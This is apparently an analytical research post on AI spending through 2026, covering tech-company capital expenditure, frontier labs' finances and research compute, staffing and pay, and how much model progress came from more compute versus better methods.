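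ChatGPT came out at the end of 2022, but total spending did not rise in 2023. Microsoft, OpenAI's partner, spent 45% more, while Amazon and Meta cut back. Google took more than a year to speed up its building. Total spending then grew by 62% in 2024 and 66% in 2025, and the companies' forecasts imply growth of 73% to 78% in 2026.

They had spent over $515 billion by the end of September 2026 and need to spend roughly as much in the fourth quarter as in the third to meet those forecasts. Microsoft lowered its forecast by $5 billion in October because other firms were late in delivering capacity. Its finance chief, Amy Hood, said customers still wanted more than Microsoft could supply, as Chittum (2026) reports in *Why Big Tech earnings are a crucial report card*.

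For 2027, Amazon expects to spend "meaningfully more" and Alphabet expects its spending to "increase significantly", but neither has given a number. Fitzgerald thinks the four companies will probably spend $1 trillion in total. That would be about 37% more than in 2026, half that year's growth rate.

The companies may find it hard to raise their spending much faster. Their combined free cash flow, the cash their operations generate minus capital expenditure, was $62 billion in the year to September 2026, down from $209 billion a year earlier. In the third quarter, free cash flow was negative for Amazon, Alphabet and Meta. Unless the companies' income grows quickly, they will have to borrow more or draw on their savings to keep raising their spending.

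### Why totals for 2025 differ

The table lists 2025 spending as $416 billion. Axios' *The AI investment surge is getting even bigger* (2026) gives $359 billion for the same four companies, using Bloomberg's calculations. Both figures could be correct, because "capital expenditure" has several meanings.

The main difference is in how people count finance leases, under which a company uses servers now and pays for them over their useful life. Epoch AI found that companies report these leases to investors differently. Suppose a company leases $10 billion of servers and pays for them over five years. Microsoft's definition would add $10 billion to its capital expenditure in the first year. Meta's would add about $2 billion in each of the five years. Alphabet's would add nothing, because it includes only cash paid for property and equipment.

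Microsoft acquired about $29 billion of equipment through finance leases in 2025. Excluding those leases lowers the total from $416 billion to $387 billion, which closes half the gap with Bloomberg's figure. Much of the remaining gap may be due to Microsoft's financial year, which ends in June. Its annual figure for 2025 therefore includes the second half of 2024, when it was spending less.

Epoch AI also counts Oracle, another large builder of data centres, and finds that spending by the five companies grew by 72% a year between mid-2023 and the end of 2025, a rate that doubles spending about every 15 months.

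Other data centres are almost absent from all the investment totals. Meta owns 20% of projects in Louisiana and Texas that are expected to cost $41 billion. Other investors are paying for the remaining 80%, and Meta will rent the finished buildings from 2028 and 2029. Epoch AI leaves out ordinary rental agreements like these, partly because companies publish less detail about them, and warns that this understates total investment.

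The amount spent on AI is even harder to determine, since none of the companies publishes that figure. About $38 billion of Amazon's $135 billion in spending in 2025 went to businesses other than its cloud service, including warehouses, trucks and satellites. The cloud service's spending also covers a lot of ordinary computing. Google's data centres run its search engine and YouTube as well as its AI models.

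### The worldwide figure

Goldman Sachs' *Global AI Investment Is Forecast to Exceed $1 Trillion in 2026* (August 2026) counts as AI investment everything the large American technology companies spend above their 2022 level. Applying this method to the table gives about $260 billion for 2025, well below both published totals.

Company totals also leave out private companies, most smaller public ones and nearly all those outside the United States, including large firms in China and South Korea. Goldman Sachs added their spending using company forecasts and press reports, and excluded leases where it could to avoid counting the same hardware twice. It estimated worldwide AI investment in 2026 at about $1 trillion, or 0.9% of the world's economic output.

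At the time, analysts expected the large American companies to spend $794 billion in total in 2026. That is about $200 billion less than Goldman Sachs's worldwide figure for AI alone. It is also about $200 billion more than Goldman Sachs's figure for AI investment within the United States, $581 billion, because some of the companies' spending is abroad and some is unrelated to AI.

The weakest assumption is that all growth since 2022 is due to AI. Amazon would surely have built some new warehouses and ordinary data centres anyway. Goldman Sachs checked its result against the profits of AI suppliers and against official statistics on investment and trade. Both checks gave around $1 trillion, so a very large error is unlikely. But the profits check also compares current profits with analysts' 2022 forecasts, so it could count some of the same unrelated growth as AI investment.

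On average, the three methods put total AI investment since 2022 at $1.8 trillion by the end of 2026. More than half of that will have come in 2026.

### What the labs have raised and promised

Frontier labs appear in these totals mostly as customers. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), which the company filed in October before selling shares to the public, gives an unusually detailed picture of one lab's finances. Anthropic's own capital expenditure in the first half of 2026 was $482 million (Tully, 2026, *Anthropic's S-1, by the numbers*), less than Amazon spent in a day.

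Anthropic had raised far more than that. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, Mowshowitz (2026) calculates from the filing that the company had raised $141 billion and still had $131 billion. Tully puts its cash and short-term investments at $122 billion. By either figure, Anthropic still held most of what it had raised. It had received $65 billion in late May, and the business was by then bringing in more cash than it used.

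Anthropic's share sale in November raised another $81.3 billion, the most of any initial public offering, according to CBS News's *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* (2026). Nearly all of this should go to the company, since existing shareholders planned to sell only about 3% of the shares on offer, according to its *Amendment No. 3 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) from two days before trading began.

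Anthropic has promised to spend much more still, though reports on its October filing gave very different totals. The $417 billion that Hoffman and colleagues reported covers leases. Kahn (2026), in *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute*, counts at least $475 billion in purchases from cloud companies, and as much as $750 billion including chip leases. An updated filing a week later gave a single total of $895.4 billion, which includes contracts signed after September. Almost all of that total is for compute and infrastructure.

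Anthropic will spend this money over about two decades, according to Rijo (2026) in *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute*. The company expects to pay $69.8 billion, or about 8% of the total, in the year from October 2026, and to incur nearly half of the total by the end of 2030, according to AdValorem's *Anthropic's Amended S-1* (2026). Of the total, $213.8 billion depends on conditions that haven't been met or belongs to contracts that can still be ended.

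Anthropic's revenue in the third quarter was $17 billion. A full year at that level would bring in $68 billion, not quite enough to cover even the first year's payments. The company still had good reason to sign long contracts. It made an operating loss of $567 million that quarter, mainly because it had rented $5 billion of compute at short notice, at much higher prices than it pays under its long-term deals.

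OpenAI's figures come mostly from announcements and press reports. It raised $122 billion in March 2026, about 12 times as much as in 2023, at a valuation of $852 billion. Its best-known promise is Stargate, a plan with several partners to invest $500 billion in data centres over four years, with $100 billion of it starting immediately, according to R&D World's *Data Infrastructure*. The plan was a statement of intent, so it is weaker evidence of future spending than a signed contract that Anthropic cannot cancel.

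Investment in xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, is harder to isolate because the rocket company SpaceX owns it. SpaceX raised $75 billion by selling shares to the public in June 2026, and the total rose to $85.7 billion after the banks running the sale used their option to buy more, according to Inquisitr's *Anthropic prices IPO at $83 a share, with valuation near $1.5 trillion* (2026). Some of that money will pay for rockets and satellites.

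SpaceX also rents compute to Anthropic, one of xAI's main competitors. According to SpaceX's prospectus, Anthropic agreed to pay $1.25 billion a month until May 2029 to use a data centre in Memphis. That comes to $45 billion over three years, but either company can end the deal with 90 days' notice, so only about $3.75 billion is certain at any time.

Deals like this make it easy to count the same money several times. Amazon, for example, invested $8 billion in Anthropic between 2023 and 2025 (Cape Fear Advisors, *Anthropic, Adding It Up*) and also sells it compute. Suppose a cloud company invests $10 billion in a lab, the lab promises to spend that money on renting the company's servers, and the company buys $10 billion of servers to rent out. The news will report $10 billion raised, $10 billion promised and $10 billion spent. These add up to $30 billion, but there are only $10 billion of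 servers. The best measure of how much has gone into AI so far is therefore what companies have spent on data centres and equipment, plus the labs' salaries and other running costs.

### From data centres to ideas

Technology companies use data centres to run experiments, train models for release and answer users' questions, but do not publish how they divide computing time among these uses. Capital expenditure therefore gives only a loose upper limit on the compute available for research, and it leaves out researchers' pay. The most interesting experiments may be far too small to show up in these figures, since a $10,000 trial of a new idea is smaller than the rounding in the table above.

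The best-funded labs no longer lack money for cheap experiments. In October, Anthropic held $131 billion and had $69.8 billion in payments due over the next year. After setting aside money for those payments, it could still have paid for 12,000 projects as expensive as the Transformer, at about $5 million each. If it leaves promising ideas of that kind untested, the likely reasons are a shortage of capable people or of chips at short notice, or a belief that the effort would be more useful elsewhere.

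Researchers have had little time to use most of the capacity that the boom has paid for. About 65% of Alphabet's spending on technical infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026 went to servers and networking equipment, which it expects to last around six years. The rest went to data centres, which last from seven to 40 years. By the end of the year, researchers had run few experiments on the chips bought that autumn and none in the data centres still being built.

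The growth in spending matters to Christiano's argument, which allows for fast progress while spending is still accelerating. Goldman Sachs estimates that AI investment above the 2022 level totaled about $800 billion in the three years to 2025 and $1 trillion in 2026. The running total therefore slightly more than doubled in a year, compared with three and a half doublings in his example of a sudden $1 trillion.

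The real rise was much less abrupt but still very fast. If research budgets grew even roughly as fast, AI in 2026 was not yet the mature, crowded field in which he would expect only small gains. Data on data centre spending is not enough to determine whether research budgets grew that fast.

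## How much of that money pays for research?

Only a small part of the money spent on AI pays for research. In 2025, five of the largest frontier labs probably used $20 billion to $30 billion of compute for research and training, while the four big technology companies spent $416 billion on capital expenditure. The compute figure is a rough estimate and includes a lot of work other than the search for new ideas. Staff numbers, pay and published papers cover some of what it misses, but each has its own problems.

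### Experiments and final training runs

The estimate that OpenAI spent $5 billion on research compute in 2024 rests on press reports about documents OpenAI showed investors that September. The reports listed $3 billion for training, $1.8 billion for answering users and $1 billion for research compute. The $1 billion was one year's share of a cost that OpenAI was spreading over "multiple years". Epoch AI assumed two years, which makes $2 billion spent in 2024, or $5 billion with training. If OpenAI was using three years, the total would be $6 billion. The documents also relied on forecasts for the last months of the year.

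The cost of the final training runs is no more certain. For GPT-4.5, the largest of them, Epoch AI's low estimates (40,000 chips for 90 days at $1.50 per chip-hour) give a cost of $130 million, and its high estimates (100,000 chips for 165 days at $3) give $1.2 billion. The true cost is probably well inside that range, because chip count, run length and price would all have to be low, or all high, to reach either end. Even at $1.2 billion, the run would have used less than a quarter of OpenAI's research compute.

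In March 2026, Denain and Wu checked whether other companies show the same pattern. MiniMax and Z.ai, two much smaller Chinese developers, had disclosed their spending on research compute when they listed their shares in Hong Kong that January. Final training runs accounted for 9.6% of research compute spending at OpenAI ($5 billion in total), 22.6% at MiniMax ($141 million) and 12.3% at Z.ai ($216 million).

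Denain and Wu compared each Chinese company's spending over a year with the models it released over a year that began one quarter later, since a lab pays for a model's research months before the release. They then estimated the cost of each final training run from the number of operations it took. Suppose a run takes 10²⁴ operations on chips that can do at most 989 trillion a second. At a realistic quarter of that speed, one chip does about 8.9 × 10¹⁷ operations an hour, so the run needs 1.12 million chip-hours and costs about $2.2 million at $2 per chip-hour. Denain and Wu did not know the real speeds and prices, so they drew 50,000 random combinations from plausible ranges to see how much the result would vary.

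The share that pays for research varies a good deal. Hailuo 02, one of MiniMax's video models, could have cost from $5 million to $51 million to train. Excluding the company's video models lowers the share it spent on final training runs to about 12%, with a 90% range of 6% to 24%. This slightly understates the share, because the total still includes research on those models. Z.ai's figure covers only the compute it rented for research, so any experiments on its own servers would further lower the share it spent on final runs.

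These are also shares of money, not of computation. A final run keeps its chips busy, but experiments leave them idle between jobs and while someone looks for a bug. If chips ran at 30% of their peak speed in final runs and 15% in everything else, final runs would do 18% of the computation with a tenth of the money.

Final runs are a minority of research compute at all three companies, even with generous allowances for error. The rest includes the search for better methods, but also generating training data with existing models and training models that are never released. Many experiments only check whether a known method still works at a larger size. A hypothetical lab might divide $1 billion of research compute into $100 million for final runs, $300 million for generating data, $300 million for unreleased models and $300 million for experiments. If a third of the spending on experiments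 went to testing new ideas, that would be 10% of the lab's research compute, the same as for final runs. No lab has published such a breakdown, so the real share could be much higher or lower.

Denain and Wu also considered whether companies behind the frontier can skip some of the exploration. A follower can read the leaders' papers, hear rumours about what worked or train on the output of a leader's model. MiniMax's higher share of final runs fits this idea, and Anthropic has accused the company of extracting over 13 million exchanges from Claude. Z.ai's share does not fit, and three companies are too few to settle the question. The possibility still matters when judging how easy a gain was, because a method that a follower can copy at almost no cost may have taken the leader hundreds of failed experiments to find.

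### Research compute in 2025 and 2026

Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) notes that OpenAI's compute spending more than doubled in 2025, to a reported $16 billion. Its research compute grew more slowly because serving users took a larger share. According to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026), OpenAI split its compute about evenly between research and users that year, which puts research at around $8 billion, up 60%. OpenAI planned to spend about $50 billion on compute in 2026, of which research would get about $25 billion if the split stayed the same.

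Anthropic's figures for 2026 are firmer, since they come from its filing for a stock market listing. Its research and development expenses were $9.74 billion in the first half of the year, according to Research & Development World. Anthropic's revenue and operating loss imply total costs of about $17 billion for those six months, so research and development made up 57% of the total.

The $9.74 billion total includes researchers' pay as well as research compute, and Anthropic's compute and infrastructure for all purposes cost $8.945 billion in the same period, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Filing Shows $8.945 Billion in Compute and Infrastructure Expense* (2026). The two figures overlap, so adding them would count research compute twice. In 2025, about 60% of Anthropic's compute spending went to research. If that share stayed the same in early 2026, Anthropic would have spent around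 $5.4 billion on research compute in six months, compared with $4.1 billion in all of 2025.

Spending then rose again. Josh You (2026) reports in *Anthropic's compute spending is increasing by 4x per year* that Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on compute and infrastructure in the third quarter alone. Some of the increase reflects higher prices rather than more computing power, because half of that sum went on expensive short-term contracts. Chip rental prices had already risen by about 30% across the industry by May. Over longer periods, spending growth understates the growth in computing power, because a dollar usually buys about 30% more of it each year.

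Google, Meta and SpaceX do not report what their AI labs spend on compute, but we can make a rough estimate from how many chips the labs have. Epoch AI expresses each lab's capacity as an equivalent number of H100s, a standard Nvidia chip. Its central estimates for the end of 2025 are 1.7 million for OpenAI, 1.6 million for Google DeepMind, 1.2 million for Anthropic, 1 million for Meta's lab and 0.6 million for SpaceX's. OpenAI spent about $9,200 on compute in 2025 for each H100 equivalent it had at the end of the year, and Anthropic spent about $5,700. At those rates, the other three labs used $18 billion to $29 billion of compute. If half of those three labs' compute went to research, all five labs together used $21 billion to $27 billion of research compute. DeepMind's capacity could be a third lower or more than half higher than the central estimate, so we can only narrow the total to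 about $20 billion to $30 billion.

The middle of that range is 6% of what the four technology companies invested in 2025. The comparison is loose, because a year's rent covers only part of a chip's price and much of the investment went into buildings that were not yet open. Still, most of the gap is real. Epoch AI estimates that the five labs together used less than half of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025. Much of the rest probably went to smaller developers, cloud customers, and the systems that choose posts and advertisements for people's feeds.

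The labs themselves may provide more detail. In *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, Anthropic proposed in September 2026 that frontier labs publish how they allocate compute. It estimated that in one week in July, safety work used about 6% of its research compute and research done by AI systems used about 12%, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Estimated Safety Work Used 6% of AI Research Compute in July* (2026). A large training run can start or finish within a week, so these shares may not be typical. Neither figure measures how much compute went to testing new ideas.

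### Researchers

Employment at the labs has grown quickly, but more slowly than their compute. Press reports imply that OpenAI's workforce has been growing by a factor of about 1.7 a year and Anthropic's by about 3. The headcounts themselves are disputed. Market research firms have put OpenAI's staff since the end of 2023 at about twice the number reported in the press, but Noam Brown, a researcher at OpenAI, has cautioned against the higher counts. An anonymous *Private Company Research Note* reports that Anthropic's total staff rose from 2,300 to about 3,000 in the first quarter of 2026.

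These headcounts include salespeople, lawyers and everyone else on the payroll. A company that triples its workforce to serve new customers may have hired few extra researchers. Lists of contributors, such as OpenAI's for GPT-3 and GPT-4, are closer to a count of technical staff. But each list covers one project, and a lab can become more generous about who it credits.

Headcount also leaves out how much each researcher can do. An idea is of little use without the compute to test it, and idle chips are of no use without ideas. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, uses a formula from Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, in which progress in methods is proportional to

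labor^0.55 × (research compute)^0.45.

If a lab triples its labor and keeps the same compute, progress speeds up by a factor of 3^0.55, or about 1.8. If it triples both, progress is three times as fast. The exponents are assumed rather than measured, but under any formula of this kind, counting only people is misleading when their compute is also growing.

Coding agents, AI systems that write and run programs on their own, add another complication. Anthropic reported that its contributors merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021 to 2024. That need not mean eight times as much research, because coding is only part of the work and people use more code per project when code is easier to produce. Kwa (2026) applied several standard economic models to the figure, and in all of them coding agents alone more than doubled a researcher's output. This assumes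 that the new code is as good as the old and no wordier. Kwa works at METR, a group that evaluates AI systems, and says some colleagues there disagree.

If Kwa is right, 1,000 researchers in 2026 did the work of more than 2,000 a few years earlier. The agents do not appear in any headcount. They run on chips, so their cost is part of the compute bill, and some of what labs now spend on compute pays for labor.

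This makes it hard to say which input is responsible when research speeds up. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) found that Anthropic's research had accelerated over the past year and, by Tadepalli's account, attributed 80% of the acceleration to AI. Tadepalli puts AI's share below half. When researchers become more productive, their company has a strong reason to buy them more compute for experiments, and Tadepalli argues that this extra compute accounts for much of the acceleration.

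### Pay

The two Chinese companies, MiniMax and Z.ai, spent much less on staff than on research compute. According to Epoch AI, which cites their listing documents, MiniMax spent $48 million on staff and $142 million on research compute in the first nine months of 2025. Z.ai spent $72 million on staff and $183 million on research compute in six months. The staff figures cover all employees, so researchers' pay must have been lower still.

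American labs pay far more per person. In 2025, Meta offered leading researchers enormous pay packages, but these offers are poor evidence of typical pay because they went to the few people every lab wanted.

Anthropic had an adjusted profit margin of 15% in the third quarter, excluding pay in shares and $2 billion of charges for matching employees' donations (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic's growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter*). On $17 billion of revenue, that is an adjusted profit of about $2.5 billion, but the company actually lost $567 million. Subtracting the donation charges from the $3.1 billion difference leaves around $1.1 billion of pay in shares, assuming there were no other large adjustments. Even if Anthropic had 6,000 employees by then, twice the number reported for March, they received an average of over $180,000 each in shares that quarter, or more than $700,000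 a year before salary. Cottier and colleagues' median for an AI researcher was $330,000 a year, including shares.

High pay shows how much the labs value researchers, but it can easily lead people to overestimate how much research the labs get. If two labs bid for the same person and the salary doubles, spending on research rises without adding a researcher. Changing labs may even slow that person's work for a few months. In the longer run, high pay should draw in capable people from physics, finance and other fields, though training them takes time.

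### Papers

Conference submissions include work by universities and small companies, which the labs' accounts leave out. NeurIPS, one of the largest machine learning conferences, received 6,743 submissions in 2019 and 21,575 in 2025, by its organisers' counts, an increase of about 21% a year. Submissions to ICLR, another leading conference, grew by about 43% a year, from 1,591 in 2019 to around 19,000 for 2026. The field's apparent growth therefore depends heavily on which conference one picks. Both counts also include papers that other conferences had already rejected.

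Language models have made the counts harder to interpret, because they let people write papers much faster. This can help when the experiments are done and only the writing remains, but it can also produce thousands of papers with nothing new in them. In October 2025, arXiv, a website where researchers post papers before publication, stopped accepting computer science surveys and opinion papers that hadn't already passed peer review. It had been receiving large numbers of them, which it blamed partly on language models.

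Commercial secrecy distorts the count in the opposite direction. Google published the Transformer, but a lab that found something comparable today would have a strong reason to keep it secret. When METR examined Anthropic's research, the company redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, to remove confidential information that "could accelerate other AI developers". Some of the world's best-funded research therefore adds little or nothing to the number of papers. That number can rise while the share of important results that are published falls.

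### Growth compared

The table shows how fast each measure has grown. The periods differ, so the last column converts the growth to a yearly factor.

| Measure | Period | Change | Growth per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, spending on research compute | 2024 to 2025 | $5 billion to about $8 billion | 1.6× |
| OpenAI, capacity for all uses (H100 equivalents) | end of 2023 to end of 2025 | 103,000 to 1.7 million | 4× |
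| Anthropic, spending on compute for all uses | 2023 to third quarter of 2026 | $433 million to nearly $40 billion a year | 4× |
| OpenAI, all employees | recent trend | | 1.7× |
| Anthropic, all employees | recent trend | | 3× |
| OpenAI, contributors listed for GPT-3 and GPT-4 | 2020 to 2023 | 25 to 284 | 2.2× |
| NeurIPS submissions | 2019 to 2025 | 6,743 to 21,575 | 1.2× |
| ICLR submissions | 2019 to 2026 | 1,591 to about 19,000 | 1.4× |

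Pay is missing because the available figures cover different groups of people, so a growth rate calculated from them would mostly reflect differences between the groups.

Compute has grown much faster than the number of people. At OpenAI, capacity per employee has risen by a factor of about 2.4 a year, though users take a growing share of it. The boom has therefore raised compute per researcher more than the number of researchers. If researchers had many good ideas but too few chips to test them, they can now test them quickly. If they were short of ideas, the extra chips help much less, and the number of researchers is a better guide to how thoroughly they have searched for easy gains.

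### The amounts Christiano named

In 2021, Christiano guessed that the world was spending about $10 billion a year on AI research. In 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic alone spent about $12 billion on research compute. They would spend about $44 billion on research in 2026 if OpenAI gave half of its planned compute to research and Anthropic's research expenses continued at the rate of the first half. The 2026 figure includes only compute for OpenAI, but both compute and pay for Anthropic. It also leaves out every other lab and all universities, so total spending on AI research must be well above it.

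The trillions that Christiano expected also covered chip research and new computing clusters. By that broad definition, the world has already spent more than $1 trillion since 2022. The frontier labs have spent far less on research. At $44 billion a year, OpenAI and Anthropic would need almost 23 years to spend $1 trillion on research.

Yudkowsky's threshold for leaning slightly toward Christiano's view was $50 billion spent on particular projects. Whether any project has reached it depends on which spending counts. If OpenAI spent what it planned, its compute from 2024 to 2026 cost about $73 billion, but only about $38 billion of that was for research. The rest was for answering users, which helps pay for research but tests few new methods.

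Christiano's argument also depends on how fast research spending has grown, and his two guesses for 2021, $10 billion and $1 billion, imply very different rates. If spending rose from $10 billion to $44 billion in five years, it grew by about 34% a year, and at that pace the total spent to date doubles roughly every two years and four months. If it started at $1 billion, both annual spending and the total spent to date more than doubled every year. The first case is fairly close to the steady growth under which Christiano expects small steps. In the second, spending has grown so fast that researchers could still be working through gains that were easy to find all along.

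## How much progress came from more computing and how much from better methods?

Most of the improvement in the best language models up to early 2025 came from more compute. Better methods also helped, but much of their measured benefit comes from two changes that become more valuable as compute grows. Spending on compute therefore produced part of the improvement that appears to come from better methods. There is much less evidence about the reasoning models that have appeared since late 2024.

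### The 22,000-fold estimate

The best-known estimate comes from Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic progress in language models*. They gathered results for 231 models from 2012 to 2023 and compared how well each predicted text from Wikipedia and an older collection called the Penn Treebank. They started from a formula for a model's loss, which measures how badly it predicts text:

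L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

N is the number of parameters, D is the number of tokens in the training text, and E is the loss that no model could avoid. The other letters are constants. Ho and colleagues assumed that better methods have the same effect as increasing N and D by fixed percentages each year, and they estimated the percentages that best fit the data. They found that the compute needed to reach a given loss halved about every eight months, with a 95% range of roughly five to 14 months.

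At that rate, better methods contributed a factor of about 22,000 between 2014 and 2023. Compute grew about a million-fold over the same years. Because these factors multiply, the natural way to divide the credit is by their logarithms, which add. A million is 10^6 and 22,000 is about 10^4.3, so compute gets 6 parts out of 10.3, or nearly 60%. Ho and colleagues also divided the improvement in loss directly and credited scaling with 60% to 95% of it.

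No one has observed a 22,000-fold gain, and Ho and colleagues point out that their data do not contain even a 10,000-fold one. They assumed that every lab had equally good methods at any given time. The researcher Parker Whitfill argued that this assumption could make the estimated growth rate as much as nine times too high. In a later review for Epoch AI, Ho called the objection "potentially quite a devastating rebuttal".

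In the same review, Ho guessed that methods and data together were improving about tenfold a year, with an 80% range of twofold to 50-fold. But Ho was also suspicious of such high rates. DeepSeek-V3 came out almost six years after GPT-2, so at tenfold a year it should be about a million times as efficient, yet the two models have fairly similar designs.

### Small changes at small scale

Gundlach and colleagues looked for the 22,000-fold gain in experiments. They took a modern Transformer with 3.6 million parameters and replaced one part at a time with an older or simpler version. The largest gain, 1.87-fold, came from rescaling the network's internal numbers before each layer's main calculation instead of after it. A newer rule for adjusting the parameters gave a factor of 1.67, a newer way of encoding word order gave 1.44, and a newer activation function, which shapes the signals inside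 the network, gave 1.17. Changing how the size of the parameter adjustments varies during training made less than a 5% difference.

The changes had a smaller combined effect than these figures suggest. Reversing four changes made since 2017 should have made the Transformer 3.55 times less efficient, but the measured factor was only 1.33. Gundlach and colleagues compare this to putting a Model T engine in a modern car. The engine would probably perform worse there than in the car it was built for, so the test would exaggerate how much engines have improved.

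Even with the switch from the LSTM to the Transformer, all the tested changes gave a gain of just 7.9 at this scale. Gundlach and colleagues then added rough estimates from other research:

- 2 for mixture-of-experts designs, which use only part of the network for each token
- 3 for better data
- 1.6 for better ways of splitting text into tokens

The product is about 76, which leaves a 290-fold gap to 22,000.

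### Gains that grow with compute

The gap shrinks considerably if some methods help large models more than small ones. To test whether some do, Gundlach and colleagues trained Transformers with 1.6 million to 29 million parameters and LSTMs of similar sizes. After subtracting an unavoidable loss of 1.9, they found that the remaining loss fell faster with training compute, C, for the Transformer (in proportion to C^−0.093) than for the LSTM (C^−0.067).

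The small difference between the exponents matters over a long range of compute. Ten times as much compute removes 19% of the Transformer's avoidable loss and 14% of the LSTM's. To remove 19%, the LSTM would need 10^(0.093/0.067), or about 24, times as much compute. Each tenfold increase in compute therefore makes the Transformer's advantage about 2.4 times as large. The Transformer with older parts had an exponent of 0.089, close to the modern Transformer's 0.093, so replacing those parts helps by about the same factor at every size tested.

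The other gain that depends on scale is the 2022 correction to the balance between model size and training text. Under the 2020 formulas, a developer with ten times as much compute would make the model 5.4 times as large but use only 1.9 times as much text. Under the corrected rule, known as Chinchilla scaling after a DeepMind model, both would increase about 3.2 times. In very large runs, the old rule produced models much too big for the amount of text they were trained on.

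Gundlach and colleagues extrapolated these results to 1.3 × 10²² operations, the typical compute of a notable model in 2023. The table shows the gains over the LSTM.

| Change | Gain | Logarithm (base 10) | Share of total |
|---|---|---|---|
| LSTM to Transformer | 352 | 2.55 | 72% |
| Better balance of model size and text | 3.7 | 0.57 | 16% |
| All other changes tested, and mixture of experts | 2.6 | 0.41 | 12% |
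| Total | 3,360 | 3.53 | 100% |

The Transformer and the better balance together make up 88% of the total on a logarithmic scale. The 12-fold gain from better data in *Pretraining progress is mostly data* would more than close the remaining 6.5-fold gap to 22,000, although that gain might be smaller in large models.

At this scale, the Transformer's 352-fold gain equals just over four years of growth in training compute, compared with two and a half years for the 29-fold gain measured in small models. It is also far above Christiano's guess of a threefold gain. If an LSTM had needed 352 times as much compute to match GPT-4, the hardware would have cost about $32 billion instead of $90 million, and nobody would have built it. More compute and the better design each made the other much more valuable, so any division of the credit between them is partly arbitrary.

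When a method's advantage grows with scale, a lab can also appear to be improving its methods when it is only using more computing. Suppose a lab adopts a mixture-of-experts Transformer and then trains larger versions without changing the design. Its methods appear to improve by about 63% a year when compared with an LSTM, but not at all when compared with an ordinary Transformer, because the gain over that baseline stays twofold.

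These estimates depend on extrapolating to training runs more than 10,000 times as large as the biggest experiments. If the difference between the two exponents were up to 25% smaller or larger, the total gain could be anywhere from 485 to 35,860. The share due to the two large changes varies less, and they account for most of the gain throughout that range.

The gain from mixture of experts may also grow with scale. Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* cites one estimate of a sevenfold gain at 10²² operations and another of a 20-fold gain at 10²⁰, far above the twofold gain that Gundlach and colleagues assumed. But other gains may shrink with scale. Forethought also cites evidence that filtering data helps small models and eventually hurts large ones.

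### Evidence from 809 models

Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson (2026), in *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?*, avoided extrapolating from tiny models by comparing 809 models released between October 2022 and March 2025. They used scores on MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice test covering many subjects, and fitted the equation

ln(y/(1 − y)) = constant + 0.79 × log₁₀(C) + period + developer + remainder.

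Here y is a model's score, corrected for guessing, and the left side is the log-odds of that score. The period term covers progress shared by the whole field, the developer term covers a company's own advantages, and the remainder covers what is specific to one model. Ten times as much compute adds 0.79 to the log-odds, which would raise a score of 50% to 69%.

After allowing for compute and developer, models from the last period, which began in mid-2024, scored 0.69 higher in log-odds than models from the first, which ended in September 2023. In the equation, a tenfold increase in compute corresponds to a gain of 0.79, so this shared progress did as much for scores as multiplying compute by about 7.5 (10^(0.69/0.79)).

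Compute grew far more than that among the top models. The best model in the first period was Meta's Llama 2 70B, which scored 30.2%, and the best in the last was GPT-4.5, which scored 84.6%. Mertens and colleagues estimate that GPT-4.5 used about 5,000 times as much training compute as Llama 2. Its score was 2.5 higher in log-odds. Compute contributed 2.9 to the change, shared progress 0.7 and the difference between the two companies 0.3. The remainder was -1.3, because GPT-4.5 did worse than expected for its compute and developer. By this method, compute accounted for 77% of Llama 2's performance and 88% of GPT-4.5's. The claim that compute explains 80% to 90% of performance at the frontier is based on these figures.

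The compute figure for GPT-4.5, about 4 × 10²⁷ operations, is an outside estimate and looks too high. Even on Epoch AI's highest assumptions of 100,000 H100 chips running for 165 days, the hardware could have done only 1.4 × 10²⁷ operations at its full rated speed of 989 trillion a second per chip. At a quarter of that speed, it would have done about 3.5 × 10²⁶, roughly 450 times as many as were used to train Llama 2. Compute would then have contributed about 2.1 of the 2.5, assuming the rest of the equation stayed the same.

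But the main result does not depend on GPT-4.5. Mertens and colleagues repeated the analysis without the outside estimates, which made DeepSeek-V3 the best late model, with a score of 73.2%. Its score was about 1.8 higher than Llama 2's in log-odds, and compute contributed 1.5 of that gain.

Methods matter much more below the frontier. Across all 809 models, compute explains 32% of the differences in scores. Among the major developers, the compute needed to score 15% fell 50-fold in about two years. Even after allowing for developer and release date, a model at the 90th percentile of compute efficiency was 41 times as efficient as one at the 10th percentile.

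Mertens and colleagues suggest that this spread could mean there is still a lot of room for better methods. But some of the spread probably comes from developers tuning their models for this kind of test. It was 186-fold on a mathematics test, where such tuning is especially likely to raise scores. Training a small model on the output of a larger one can also make the small model look more efficient than it is, because the calculation leaves out the larger model's compute.

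### Reasoning models

Mertens and colleagues left out ten reasoning models, which write out long chains of thought before answering, because they had no data on the extra compute those models use to answer. Including them made frontier progress appear less dependent on training compute, though compute was still the largest factor. Gundlach and colleagues also left out reasoning, so we can learn little from either study about one of the main sources of recent progress.

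Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025) estimates that GPT-5, released in August 2025, took less compute to train than GPT-4.5 but did better at many useful tasks, including coding and search. OpenAI put more effort into the training after pretraining, where new reasoning methods had made extra compute unusually valuable. Epoch AI estimates that those methods cut the pretraining compute needed for a given level of performance by about a factor of ten. In its example, a lab that spends $2 million on later training needs $20 million of pretraining with the new methods, instead of $200 million without them.

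This is a large gain from better methods at the frontier, but it also gave labs another kind of training to scale up. One estimate is that compute for this later training was growing tenfold every four months. Labs could increase it that quickly at little cost while it was a small part of the total. But three tenfold increases would take spending on it from $2 million to $2 billion, far more than the pretraining costs it was meant to save. Epoch AI therefore expected the total compute for final training runs to start growing again.

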